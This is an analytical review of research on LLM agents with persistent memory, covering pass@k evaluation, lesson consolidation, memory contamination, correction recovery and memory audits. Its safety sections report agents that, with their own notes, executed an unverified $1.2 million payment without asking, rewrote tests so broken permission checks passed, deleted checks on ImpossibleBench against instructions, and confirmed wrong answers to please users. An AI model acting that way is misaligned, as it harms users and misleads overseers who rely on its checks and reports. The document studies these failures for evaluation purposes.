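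Checking against the source is the better design when a reliable source exists, as with facts from a document or a tool's output. When an agent draws lessons from its own work, the source is its own log. The log in the travel-certificate example shows a rejected payment, but it may not show why the payment failed. Zhang and Li warn that a model may approve a plausible claim when the source lacks the knowledge needed to judge it. If error reproduction has already occurred, the log will support the faulty rule, because the agent followed that rule when it produced the log. The reviewers in the study by Zhu, Qi and colleagues also had the task's rules, which were evidence unaffected by the agent's mistakes.

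An evaluation of any such gate should therefore start some runs with a mostly correct memory store and others with a mostly false one. In half the runs of each kind, the gate should have access to the original source.

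## Does a lower score with memory mean lost ability?

An agent's score may fall as its memory fills, either because it can no longer solve some tasks or because it solves them less often. The average score doesn't show which has happened. To find out, an evaluator has to give the agent several attempts at each task.

### What repeated attempts reveal

Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose two agents each try ten puzzles. Agent A always solves the same five and never solves the others, while agent B has a 50% chance of solving each one. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With eight attempts per puzzle, agent A still solves five, but agent B will probably solve all ten, because its chance of failing a given puzzle all eight times is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%.

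The same comparison works for one agent before and after its memory changes. If pass@1 falls while pass@k stays high, the agent can still find the solutions but does so less reliably. If pass@k falls too, the agent can no longer solve some tasks, or almost never can. Ten failures don't prove that a task is impossible, since an agent with a 10% chance of solving it will fail ten times in a row 35% of the time. Pass@k can also overstate ability when the agent can guess. Random guesses on multiple-choice questions with four options give a pass@8 of 90%, so pass@k is more informative when lucky answers are rare.

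### Lessons written from correct solutions

In ARC-AGI puzzles, the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Zhang, Lin and colleagues chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved every time without memory. They ran these puzzles through a consolidation loop, supplying the correct solution at every step. When they retested GPT-5.4 on the same puzzles with the resulting lessons, it solved only about half.

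The published figures for this result are inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues write in the abstract that GPT-5.4 fails on 54% of the problems, but in the body that its accuracy falls to 54%. Their project page includes both versions. GPT-5.4 solved 10 of 19 problems, or 52.6%, and its accuracy averaged 55.8% over ten repeats of the experiment. The failure rate is therefore about 45%, and the abstract appears to give the success rate as the failure rate.

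The damage depended on how the system wrote the lessons. GPT-5.4 solved 18 of the 19 problems when the system consolidated all the solutions in one pass, but only 10 when the solutions arrived in a stream and the system kept updating its lessons. In the ten repeats, the averages were 70.0% for one pass and 55.8% for the stream. That gap is about four standard errors, so repeated updating seems to do harm. But it is only a third of the original gap, because the one-pass result fell from 95% to 70%, so even a single round of consolidation can evidently lower the score a good deal.

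Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test to see whether GPT-5.4 had lost the ability to solve some problems. They gave it ten attempts at each of the 33 tasks it had solved at least half the time without memory. The last column below can be calculated from the other two, since tasks that GPT-5.4 never solved add nothing to the average.

| Memory | Pass@1 (%) | Solved at least once in ten attempts | Average success on those tasks (%) |
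|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 33 of 33 | 58.5 |
| After 1 round of consolidation | 55.1 | 22 of 33 | 83 |
| After 10 rounds | 38.5 | 20 of 33 | 64 |

After one round, pass@1 had barely changed, but GPT-5.4 never solved 11 of the 33 tasks. It made up for most of that loss by solving the other 22 more reliably. A plausible explanation is that a lesson commits the model to one approach, which works every time on some tasks and never on others. After ten rounds, pass@1 had fallen by 20 points to 38.5%, and pass@10 had fallen from 100% to 60.6%. If GPT-5.4 had only become less reliable, with a 38.5% chance of solving each task, it would have solved about 99% of them at least once in ten attempts.

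Choosing only tasks solved in at least half of ten attempts guaranteed a perfect pass@10 without memory. This selection explains little of the later fall, because even a task that GPT-5.4 solves only 30% of the time would be solved at least once in ten new attempts 97% of the time. How to interpret the fall depends more on whether the ten attempts used the same memory store. If they did, one unlucky set of lessons could have blocked the 13 lost tasks. If each attempt followed a new run of consolidation, the result is much stronger evidence that consolidation itself prevents the model from solving tasks.

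The larger test also casts some doubt on the smaller test's starting score of 100%. If the 33 tasks included 19 that GPT-5.4 always solves, its average without memory would be at least 79%, but it was 58.5%. Either the larger set leaves out those problems or GPT-5.4 solves them less consistently than it first appeared to. In the second case, part of the original drop would have happened without memory, because a model tends to score lower on a retest of problems chosen for its perfect score.

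### Keeping the original solutions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a drop after consolidation means that past solutions are of little use to the model. They used ARC-AGI Stream, a set of generated puzzles that combine six rules for selecting objects with seven ways of changing them. GPT-5.4 scored 38.6% without memory and 76.6% when it could read raw solutions written as code. The solutions were clearly useful, but consolidation removed most of that benefit. The table gives GPT-5.4's accuracy after 400 steps when the system updated its lessons after every example.

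| What the system could do with its lessons | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2 |
| Read existing lessons, but only add new ones | 50.0 |
| Read existing lessons, add new ones and delete old ones | 64.0 |
| Add new lessons without seeing existing ones | 70.0 |

These results only weakly support Zhang and colleagues' claim that rewriting is the most damaging single step. Preventing rewriting while still showing the system its old lessons raised accuracy by 6.8 points, which is no more than the standard deviation between runs of the default version. Also hiding the old lessons added another 20 points, but doing so lowered accuracy slightly when examples arrived eight at a time. It is safer to conclude that several parts of the process do harm, including the first summary, since no variant matched the raw solutions.

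One lesson that GPT-5 mini wrote for puzzles about recolouring the largest object lost useful detail over 50 rounds. The first version mentions maximum size, while the later one says to find the object with the highest value of some numeric attribute. The later rule is still true, but it doesn't specify size, which a solver needs to know.

A system that keeps raw solutions still needs to choose among them. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 read 400 randomly chosen puzzles with their solutions, about 250,000 tokens in all, and scored 43.4%. If the test puzzles were comparable, that is no better than consolidation. The project page also recommends selected raw records over unfiltered ones.

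Two other recent models showed the same rise and fall as Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which managed their own memory. GLM 5.2 went from 11 of 50 puzzles without memory to 22 and back to 11 after 400 steps, while GPT-5.5 went from 39 to 40 and then 34. GPT-5.5's final score is only weak evidence of a decline, because even if it lost five of the puzzles it had solved without memory and gained none, a standard sign test would give a p-value of 0.06. These counts also don't include pass@k, so the models might still be able to solve the lost puzzles, just less reliably.

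### Stores that still contain the truth

In their work on the growth of false records, Chen and colleagues built stores with a fixed share of false records about an invented fact, then had each of four models answer the same question eight times. Each attempt used a new random set of eight records. When 90% of the records were false, the models gave the right answer in 13% to 23% of attempts (pass@1), but they gave it at least once in eight attempts for 63% to 75% of questions (pass@8). Across all stores that were at least half false, pass@8 exceeded pass@1 by an average of 0.383.

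Chen and colleagues conclude that contamination makes the system less consistent but leaves its information intact. They write the score as C × s, where C is the share of questions that the system can answer at all and s is roughly how consistently it gives the right answer. For the model Granite 4.1 8B at 90% contamination, C is 0.75 and s is 0.25, which gives a score of 0.19. On this view, anyone who treats 0.19 as the share of questions the system can answer greatly underestimates that share.

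The conclusion about information is sound, but it follows largely from the design, because these stores never delete anything and so always contain the true records. The gap is also weak evidence about the models' ability to recognise the truth. A program that copied one retrieved record at random would have a 10% chance of being right on a single attempt and a 57% chance of being right at least once in eight, a gap of 47 points. The models' average gap at the same level of contamination was close to this, at 50 points, and they were right only somewhat more often than the program.

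Such a system would also be of limited use to someone who needs the answer. If seven of its eight replies are false, a person who doesn't already know the truth can't pick out the correct one, and a majority vote would choose a false one. High pass@k is more useful for programming tasks, where tests can check each attempt.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Zhang and colleagues' findings are compatible with Chen and colleagues' because repeated attempts measured different things in the two studies. Zhang and colleagues' published solver prompt includes every stored lesson, so attempts that share a store read the same lessons, and their results differ because of the model's own variation. Chen and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero, so nearly all the variation between attempts comes from drawing different records. If their system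 had read the same eight records each time, pass@8 would have been close to pass@1.

The stores also differ in what they preserve. Consolidation can replace a detailed solution with a vague lesson, and further attempts can't recover the missing detail. In a store that only adds records, a later attempt may still find the correct information. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to stores of this kind and accept that a lower score could reflect both real loss and inconsistency when a system deletes records. Using ten attempts instead of eight hardly matters by comparison. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the two extra attempts raise the chance of at least one success from 99.6% to 99.9%.

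The experiments also differ in where the system's ability comes from. GPT-5.4 could solve the puzzles before it had any memory, so bad lessons interfered with an ability it already had. In Chen and colleagues' test, the system's ability to answer depends entirely on the store, because the model has no other source for the revenue of an invented company.

For a direct comparison, an evaluator could give the same tasks to a system that rewrites lessons and one that only adds records. The evaluator would repeat each task with the retrieved text held fixed, with a new retrieval for every attempt, and with an empty store. If pass@k is high only with new retrievals, the information is in the store but the system doesn't find it consistently. If pass@k is high with an empty store but low with either kind of retrieval, the memory is preventing the model from using an ability it still has.

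### Emptying the store

Neither experiment shows damage to the model, because its weights stay the same and only the text in the prompt changes. Emptying the memory should therefore restore the original score on the puzzles and the baseline of about zero on the invented facts.

Two more results from Zhang and colleagues support this explanation. On the simulated shopping site WebShop, one of eight stored routines was to keep turning pages until a suitable product appeared, with no definition of "suitable". Deleting that routine raised the number of tasks solved from 7 to 14 out of 50 for GPT-5.4 mini and from 18 to 23 for GPT-5 mini, although each figure comes from a single run. In the ARC-AGI experiment, they used GEPA, an automatic method for improving prompts, on GPT-5.4 with a memory store that had accumulated bad lessons. The resulting prompt included an instruction to treat stored strategies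 as tentative hints and ignore them if they conflicted with the model's own reasoning. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3% with the bad lessons still in place, so the model must have been able to solve some of the problems it had been failing.

Confirming that the store causes the whole decline takes four measurements on the same tasks.

1. Test the model with an empty store before it builds any memory, using new attempts instead of those that selected the tasks.
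2. Test it with the final store.
3. Empty the store and test it again in new sessions.
4. Reload the final store and test it once more.

If the score recovers in step 3 and falls again in step 4, the stored text is responsible. Each step needs repeated attempts so that the evaluator can compare pass@1 and pass@k. In the 33-task experiment, scores without memory had a standard deviation of 5.4 points between runs. With ten runs before and ten after, the difference would have a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. That would be enough to distinguish full recovery from a 20-point loss, but not to rule out a small lasting effect.

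If the score doesn't recover after the reset, something else has most likely changed. The provider may have updated the model, or the reset may have missed a search index or cache. If the system learns by training adapters (small sets of added weights), the reset also has to remove those.

### Recovery after a correction

In normal use, someone who notices a mistake is more likely to correct the agent than to delete its memory. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tests whether such a correction works. In one problem, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, which comes to $46. The conversation falsely states that the pens cost $27 in total, so the model arrives at $55, and further turns reuse the wrong figure. The test then compresses the session into a short note. A new session receives only that note and a correction such as "the pens subtotal is wrong, recheck that", which identifies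 the error without giving the answer. The reclaim rate is the share of cases in which the model then gives exactly the right answer.

Whether the models recovered depended on what the note recorded. Neither Llama 3.1 8B nor Grok 4.3 ever recovered when the note recorded only the wrong total. When it recorded the quantities and prices instead, Llama recovered in 99% of trials and Grok in all of them. Padding the total-only notes with neutral text, so that they were at least as long as the others, didn't help.

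A reclaim rate of zero here doesn't mean that the models had lost the ability to add, because nobody could work out the correct total from "$55" and the news that the pens were wrong. When the whole conversation stayed in context, a specific correction worked in 79% of Llama's trials after one turn and in 50% after eight. The information was still available in those trials, but the model had become more likely to keep its earlier answer. Testing the same correction with the note and with the full record therefore helps show whether a correction fails because information is missing or because the model keeps its earlier answer.

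Kwon acknowledges that the design causes the loss of information, and considers the models' behaviour the real finding. Llama and Grok always declined to answer when the note was blank. When the note contained the wrong total, Llama gave a wrong answer in 17% of trials and Grok in 57%. Four models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined in both conditions. But when the response format required a number, they repeated the stored wrong total in 72% to 100% of trials, while forced guesses with a blank note never matched that total. For these problems, memory that keeps a wrong conclusion without its basis can be worse than no memory.

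These tests used notes written from templates, so they don't show how often real memory systems discard the information needed for a correction. Kwon also tested an off-the-shelf summariser from LangChain, a software toolkit for building agents. Llama recovered the correct total in 38% of trials when it had written the summary itself and in 88% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 had written it, evidently because Sonnet's summaries kept details that Llama's left out.

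Recovery tests also work for actions. On τ-bench, Kwon had eight models process product exchanges after a correction and checked the resulting database. The models made the right exchange in 76% of trials when the note included the customer's requested options and in 6% when it included only the earlier, wrong choice. The test used only 12 different cases, and some weaker models made wrong exchanges even with a blank note, so the result doesn't show that a bad note is always worse than none. A note can also be too short to hold all the evidence. When a shopping list didn't fit, the reclaim rate fell from 88% to zero, because a correct total requires every item.

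## Do safety results obtained without memory hold with it?

When developers test a model's safety before release, they can't include the memories it will build up later. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argued that such memories could change a model's effective alignment, meaning the goals and values it acts on in practice. He expects developers to add memory anyway, because a worker who can't learn is of limited use. An agent that stores its own conclusions will sometimes store one that changes how it applies its values. In Herd's example, an agent concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, so it applies its unchanged training to be helpful and harmless to people to them as well.

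Herd thinks it would be hard to block such conclusions without also blocking useful lessons. His evidence that models' values already shift during use was thin. He cited reports of ChatGPT sessions in which the model claimed to be self-aware, possibly because of its memory feature, but acknowledged that he hadn't studied them closely. He also suggested a practical test: researchers could give an agent an existing memory system and let it form new beliefs in a simulated text environment.

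One commenter on the essay, plex, took the argument to mean that most current alignment work will not work on future systems. Herd replied that agents with memory will still have a language model at their centre, so aligning and testing that model remains useful but is probably not enough. Another commenter, Raphael Roche, wrote that ChatGPT appeared to share his values as its memory file filled up, while a third, gwern, thought that the memory feature had made little difference and mostly retrieved snippets of old conversations.

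Liang and colleagues tested a narrower claim than Herd's, that a model can keep the same values and still act unsafely if it applies an old permission or procedure to the wrong task.

### From a harmless session to a new task

In each experiment, Liang and colleagues ran an agent through a scripted, harmless session and prompted it to keep a note for future sessions. They then started a fresh session, automatically loaded either the note or the raw transcript, and gave the agent a task where the permission or procedure from the first session didn't apply. The right response was the same with or without memory, so a harmful change from the no-memory baseline meant the agent had overgeneralised. The agent had no tool for writing to memory during the new task, so this is a snapshot test.

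An agent can overgeneralise when it writes a note or when it reads one. Suppose a user lets an agent delete a scratch file without asking. The agent might write "never ask this user for confirmation", and a later session that follows the note exactly will do harm. Or it might accurately write "the user let me delete one scratch file without asking", but later read that note as permission to skip confirmation for a bank transfer.

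As defined earlier, sc(H) is the set of situations in which the history warrants acting, and sc(m) is the set that the stored text covers. Let sc_π(m) be the set in which the agent π acts on the memory. An action is unwarranted when its situation x is in sc_π(m) but not in sc(H). The agent followed an overbroad note if x is in sc(m), and overgeneralised while reading if it is not. For an agent that follows its notes exactly, leaving out the condition "only in context c₀" raises the rate of harmful actions from zero to P(x ≠ c₀), the share of tasks outside that context.

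A raw transcript is the history itself, so any harm it causes must come from how the model reads it, whereas harm from a note can come from how it was written, how it is read, or both. The additional harm from notes therefore gives a rough idea of how much the writing contributes. It is rough because notes are also shorter than transcripts and more like instructions, so a model might follow them more readily even if their scope were right.

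### Skipping confirmation and safety checks

In the first experiment, agents did 20 small clean-up jobs for a software developer, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it not to ask, for example by saying "you don't need to keep asking me." The agents then faced 300 simulated high-stakes tasks. In 200 of them, an agent that looked at its environment would find a reason to ask the user before acting. In the other 100, no user was available, but the agent could run an optional check that would expose a problem. A model judge rated the stakes of the clean-up jobs at a median of 2 out of 10 and those of the new tasks at 9.

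After one such job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved a note that the user did not want to be asked to confirm actions. In a new session, a user told it to apply a payment configuration that would send about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Without memory, the agent raised the problem in all ten runs. With the note, it applied the configuration in all ten, despite instructions to be careful with irreversible actions.

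Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so 66–81% of the time and Opus 4.7 35–58%, depending on the type of task. The permissions all came from coding chores, but the notes raised the rate of unsafe actions about as much in everyday tasks, such as cancelling a care visit, as in coding. The table shows how often five models acted unsafely on the 200 tasks where they should have asked the user, averaged over everyday and coding tasks.

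| Model | No memory (%) | Raw transcript (%) | Own note (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5 | 33.4 | 80.1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.5 | 17.0 | 53.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.2 | 11.4 | 38.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3 | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 4.9 |

A developer couldn't have used the results without memory to predict how safe each model would be with notes. Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Fable 5 were almost equally safe without memory, but with notes their rates ranged from 5% to 80%.

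Opus 4.8's transcripts did as much harm as its notes, so most of its mistakes probably came from reading its memory. For Sonnet 4.6, notes did more than twice as much harm as transcripts. Transcripts were most harmful in 47 tasks where the agent had to apply a batch of decisions marked as reviewed, one of which was wrong. Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in about 83% of runs on those tasks with either form of memory. On the other 153 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely 4 to 20 times as often with notes as with transcripts. Liang and colleagues don't know why batches make this difference.

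Some of these notes may not have been too broad. A user who says "you don't need to keep asking me" may mean it generally, in which case the note is faithful. That objection is weaker for the 100 tasks with an optional check, because a user who lets an agent act without asking hasn't also told it to skip the check. The objection also doesn't apply to a second version of the experiment, in which the user said only "you should prioritize speed here." Only 32 of the 575 notes that agents wrote after this request limited it to the current task. With notes from this version, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 51% to 72% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 13% to 28%.

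### Notes about how to give feedback

In the second experiment, Liang and colleagues started with conversations in which users were upset. Some users had suffered a loss or a failure and wanted kindness instead of advice. Others were angry that vague praise had left their mistakes uncaught, and wanted stricter criticism. Agents with notes from these conversations then judged new work by the same users.

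Notes from requests for kindness made the agents more lenient. Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one in 55% of pairs, up from 21% without memory. The effect was smaller in mathematics, where the share of wrong solutions it accepted rose from 22% to 29%. In one case, Opus 4.7 calculated a probability of 66/1326, which reduces to 11/221, and then confirmed the user's answer of 12/221.

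Notes from requests for strictness led models to criticize sound arguments. Opus 4.7 reported flaws in about 1% of sound arguments without memory and 60% with such notes. The rates with notes were 65% for Sonnet 5, 54% for Fable 5 and 46% for Opus 4.8. No model exceeded 4% without notes. Fable 5 had been the least affected by notes about permission, so a model that handles one kind of memory well can still handle another badly.

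The test used only 40 sound arguments, so a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 15 points, which is far too small to explain the increase. But the size of the effect depends on the task. When the agents graded olympiad proofs as incorrect, partial, almost correct or correct, strict notes lowered the average grade of good proofs by at most about a fifth of a category.

These results also apply only when the agent writes a note, because Liang and colleagues repeated any session without one until it produced one. Opus 4.7 wrote a note about strictness in 70% of sessions, so its rate of false criticism after an average session of this kind would be closer to 43% than 60%.

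### Correct tests and impossible ones

The third experiment used the notes about stale tests described at the start of this report. On the 50 broken safeguards, nearly all the harm came from the agents' own notes. Sonnet 5 hid the defect in 82% of runs with notes, compared with 3% without memory and 1% with transcripts of the same repairs. Sonnet 4.6 was the only model whose transcripts increased the rate, from 11% to 45%.

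In most of these runs, the agent kept the test but changed the expected result to match the faulty output, so a reviewer looking for deleted tests would find nothing wrong. In 33 of the 60 runs with notes, the agents hid the faulty permission check described earlier. In 30 of those 33 runs, the rewritten test required the program to let an unknown role delete data, so the test would fail if someone later repaired the program.

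With memory, Opus 4.8's cheating rate on ImpossibleBench rose from 29% to 74%, the largest increase. The rate rose by 19 points for Opus 4.7, 16 for Sonnet 5 and 4 for Sonnet 4.6, while Fable 5's went from 18% to 19%. Memory therefore affected the newer model more in both the Opus and Sonnet families, although it affected the newer model less in the permission experiment. Developers can't assume that upgrading to a newer model will make an agent with memory safer.

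The agents cheated even though the benchmark's instructions forbid changing the tests. In one run, Sonnet 5 followed this rule at first, but after two failed submissions it read its notes, dismissed the rule as boilerplate and deleted the contradictory check. Without memory, it left the check in place in all six runs.

The 74% figure is less certain than the number of runs suggests. Opus 4.8's 2,088 runs with notes used only six notes, each applied to 348 tasks, and the published intervals cover variation between tasks but not between notes. On the broken safeguards, Opus 4.8 hid the defect in 8% of runs with notes from five repair sessions, 41% with notes from ten and 18% with notes from fifteen. The ImpossibleBench result also uses notes from ten sessions, and six different notes might have given a noticeably different rate.

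Fable 5's apparent resistance also depends partly on Liang and colleagues' decision to count runs that reached the 300-message limit as honest. Among runs that finished, Fable 5's cheating rate rose from 22% to 34%, and Opus 4.8's from 60% to 95%. Neither way of counting is clearly better, because memory also changes how many runs finish.

### How far the rates apply outside the laboratory

These percentages don't estimate how often deployed agents do harm. Liang and colleagues scripted the first sessions, simulated the high-stakes actions and chose tasks outside the scope of the notes. Every task in the permission experiment contained a problem the agent could miss, whereas most real payments and deletions are fine. If one real task in 500 resembled those in the experiment, an unsafe-action rate of 80% would mean 1.6 unsafe actions per 1,000 tasks. That could still be serious if the actions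 were large payments.

It also matters that the notes were loaded automatically, as they are in products that read a notes file at the start of each session. A system that searches its memory by similarity might never retrieve a note about deleting files while handling payroll. Unrelated text in memory, however, didn't weaken the notes' effect much. Liang and colleagues repeated the permission experiment with a profile of the user's hobbies already in memory, which took up 60% to 85% of the final file, and the rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 changed by at most 5 points.

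Five of the six models come from Anthropic. The sixth, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, hid broken safeguards in 36% of runs without memory and 96% with notes, so the problem isn't limited to one developer. In snapshot tests by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, violation rates also rose as harmless memory accumulated, which suggests that the problem doesn't depend on these scripted sessions.

The experiments are well suited to testing whether a good safety result without memory guarantees a good result with it. To show that it doesn't, it's enough to find tasks on which the same model is safe without a harmless note but unsafe with one. Measuring how often users meet such tasks would take records of real use.

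### Whether reading the notes is enough

If memory can make a model unsafe, a developer might read the stored notes instead of repeating every safety test with them loaded. This would take less work, and Liang and colleagues found much in such notes that a reader could object to. They had a model rate the breadth of 599 notes about permission, from 0 for one action on one occasion to 4 for general permission that includes irreversible actions affecting other people. The median rating was 1 for the users' instructions in context and 3 for the notes, and the model rated 93% of the notes as broader than the instruction.

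However, the ratings didn't consistently predict what an agent would do. Agents acted unsafely in 79% of runs with notes rated 2 or lower and in 86% of runs with notes rated 4. A reviewer who approved only the narrower notes would have prevented few of the unsafe actions. Only 15% of GPT-5.6's notes about permission stated a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, yet the notes still raised its unsafe-action rate in all four comparisons.

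The wording matters somewhat. When Liang and colleagues first put a longer profile of about 2,300 characters in memory, Sonnet 4.6 wrote fewer standing rules, and its unsafe-action rate fell from 80% to 53%. Notes that stated a standing rule were about as harmful as before, so the sessions that produced no such rule must have led to much less harm. A reviewer could therefore learn something about this model by looking for standing rules. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 showed no comparable improvement.

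A reviewer can judge sc(m), the situations that a note m covers, but harm depends on sc_π(m), the situations in which a particular model π acts on the note. By reading notes, a reviewer can therefore catch the obviously bad ones but can't confirm that the rest are safe.

### Summaries that pass a filter

An automated filter can miss harmful memory as well. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated political discussions between GPT-4o mini agents. They told the first agent to be either hostile or constructive and gave the later agents neutral instructions. A model kept a running summary of each discussion in fewer than 80 words. A classifier scored the toxicity of every summary and message from 0 to 1, and scores below 0.5 counted as clean.

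All the summaries from 200 pairs of discussions passed. To measure their hidden influence, Wang and colleagues define the sub-threshold propagation gap:

SPG(τ) = E[tox(vₜ₊₁) | tox(Mₜ) < τ, hostile] − E[tox(vₜ₊₁) | tox(Mₜ) < τ, neutral]

Here Mₜ is the summary, vₜ₊₁ is the next message, τ is the threshold, and "hostile" and "neutral" describe the first agent's instructions. Later messages had an average toxicity of 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one.

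Some of that gap came from outside the summary, because each agent could also read the previous message. When agents saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097. Even this figure is doubtful, because the results reported for that condition seem inconsistent. The most toxic 5% of later messages scored about 0.68 or higher, so the average toxicity should be at least 0.034. But the reported average rise over neutral discussions was only 0.012, and neutral discussions had toxicity close to zero in the other experiments. With a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was 0.015 with a standard error of 0.008, so it could be zero.

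Unlike the notes in the Memory Trap experiments, these summaries also had a hostile origin. A summary that calls a discussion heated may be accurate, and a human reader would notice the conflict. The study is therefore evidence against relying on a toxic-language filter, but not against careful reading.

Wang and colleagues recommend cleaning hostile messages before a model summarises them. This reduced the gap to less than 0.001, while rewriting the finished summaries left it at 0.086. The advice is sensible, but the comparison favours cleaning the messages. Cleaning also prevents later agents from reading the hostile originals. The system rewrote only summaries that scored above 0.5, and none of the original summaries did.

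### Remedies and their cost

Liang and colleagues propose several remedies but haven't tested them. Developers could train models to record which task a permission concerned, when the user gave it and who that user was. They could also train models to treat remembered preferences as evidence instead of instructions when the stakes are high. Or the harness could ask the user before a remembered preference authorises an irreversible action. This last option looks the most dependable because it doesn't rely on the model to interpret its own note correctly, but it brings back some of the interruptions the user wanted to avoid.

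Any such remedy could also make memory less useful. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in 18 models, most of them since replaced by newer versions. The benchmark supplies short lists of facts about a user, so it tests only how models read memory. The median failure rate was 53% on questions where the model should have ignored facts from an unrelated part of the user's life, and about 97% on questions where it should have answered objectively regardless of the user's stored beliefs.

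Pulipaka and colleagues searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a failure if any one of three replies was bad, so these rates also don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. If every reply had the same independent chance of failing, a 53% failure rate would mean that only 22% of individual replies were bad. The stored facts did contribute, since randomly swapping them between questions cut the first kind of failure by a factor of 2 to 12.

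The benchmark also includes 100 questions that a model can answer well only by using the stored facts. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a filter that passed a memory to the model only if it was similar enough to the question. At its strictest setting, the filter worked much as deleting the memory would have. It reduced failures involving unrelated facts from 50% to zero and agreement with stored beliefs from 88% to 14%, but it raised failures on the questions that needed memory from 20% to 97%.

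## Choosing a test design for the claim being made

A sound test can still fail to support the conclusion someone draws from it. *Deployment-Memory LLM Test-Time Training Should Require Behavioral Evidence Beyond Perplexity*, a 2026 position paper by Song, Chen and colleagues, calls one version of this problem "evidence migration". Researchers collect evidence for a narrow claim, and they or their readers later use it for a broader one. The paper is about systems that update a model's weights during use, but the same thing can happen with written notes. GPT-4o's 99% on the Game of 24 shows that the model could save a program and reuse it, but provides very little evidence about whether an assistant will learn a user's preferences.

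### From a rising score to later behaviour

Song and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence. Stream evidence shows that a model does better on material close to what it has just processed, such as the next pages of the same document. Bridge evidence shows that the model has taken in some information, for instance by giving the correct answer a higher probability than before, without the original text. Deployment evidence shows that something a user mentioned once changes what the model does later, when the original conversation is no longer in context. This level requires that the model can still use the information after a delay and when a question is worded differently, that corrections replace old facts, and that unrelated behaviour stays the same.

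A small experiment shows why bridge evidence isn't enough. Researchers taught invented access codes to three Qwen3 models with a single weight update per code. The update made the correct code more probable, but none of the models produced it when asked. A stronger update to the smallest model raised recall to 73%, but the model then passed only 10% of checks on unrelated behaviour, down from 98%. The experiment shows only that a higher probability doesn't guarantee recall. One update is a weak method, so the result doesn't rule out useful memory from weight updates.

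These levels also apply to written memory. Stream evidence would be a score that rises during a live-memory run on related tasks. Bridge evidence would show that the store contains the right information and that the system can retrieve it. Deployment evidence would require an agent in a new session to act on the information in a task that doesn't mention it, and to ignore it where it doesn't apply. The agents that rewrote correct tests because of a note about stale ones had the note in context but failed this last requirement.

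*RAG in a Trenchcoat* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap between retrieving information and using it. In one scenario, a user mentions in passing that every public endpoint, an address to which outside programs can send requests, must limit how often they do so. In a later session, the user asks for a new password-reset endpoint without repeating the rule. A deliberately simple memory system would have scored perfectly on a test of retrieval, since it retrieved the passage with the rule in all 20 scenarios of this kind, but the model applied the rule in only 7. In 12 of the 13 failures, the model had the user's original words in its context.

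### Designs and controls for five claims

The table matches common claims about models with memory to the tests that can support them. Every design in which the model writes to memory also needs several independent runs.

| Claim | Design | Necessary control | What the result can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do this alone | Clear the store before every item | A check that no copy of the memory remains | How the model behaves after months of use |
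| The model does this with a given memory | Freeze the store and run the same items with and without it | Unrelated text of the same length | What happens after further writing, or with another model |
| The agent improves with use | Live-memory run in which the agent answers before it writes | The same tasks, order, feedback and number of attempts, with memory cleared between items | Whether the gain extends to different kinds of task |
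| The agent's errors grow | Live-memory run that starts with a known error, with regular snapshots | An identical run that starts with the correct entry | How often such errors arise in ordinary use |
| The agent's notes are accurate | Compare the notes with the transcript or with facts fixed in advance | A reader that tries to answer from somebody else's notes | Whether the agent will find its notes and use them properly |

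A product description can combine several of these claims. If a company says that its assistant "safely learns your codebase", evaluators need a live-memory run to test whether it learns, and safety tests on snapshots from different stages of that run to test whether it does so safely. Both are needed, even if the result of one is good.

### Reconstructing a user from the store

An evaluator needs to know what an agent's notes should contain to check whether they are accurate and complete. Nobody has that information for a real user, so *MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou et al., 2026) uses 50 simulated users. Each has 31 hidden traits, which cover skills, knowledge, past events, self-image and preferences about how to receive help. A language model plays the user and asks an agent for help with 31 ordinary tasks, each of which gives one trait a chance to come up without naming it. In one task, the user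 asks whether to pay off a loan early, and the follow-up questions show that the user refuses to let their emergency savings fall below a fixed level.

After the last task, another model tries to reconstruct every trait, once from the whole store and once from only the five entries that the memory system's own search returns. A judge scores each reconstruction against the hidden trait from 0 to 1. As in the tests of agents over 50 to 200 sessions, comparing the two scores separates failures to retrieve a trait from failures to write it to memory, provided that the user revealed the trait at all. For the three systems with comparable whole-store results, about 94% of traits either were recoverable or had come up in conversation according to a judge that read the transcripts.

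The agents completed more than 99.8% of the tasks, but so did an agent with no memory, so task success did not measure what the agents had stored. The three systems scored between 0.61 and 0.62 when the reader saw the whole store, and between 0.47 and 0.54 when it saw only five entries found by each system's own search. A plain log of every turn was narrowly the best with the whole store, while a system that writes and links notes was the best with search. Past events were the hardest to recover. With search, the systems scored between 0.24 and 0.35 on them, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 on preferences about help.

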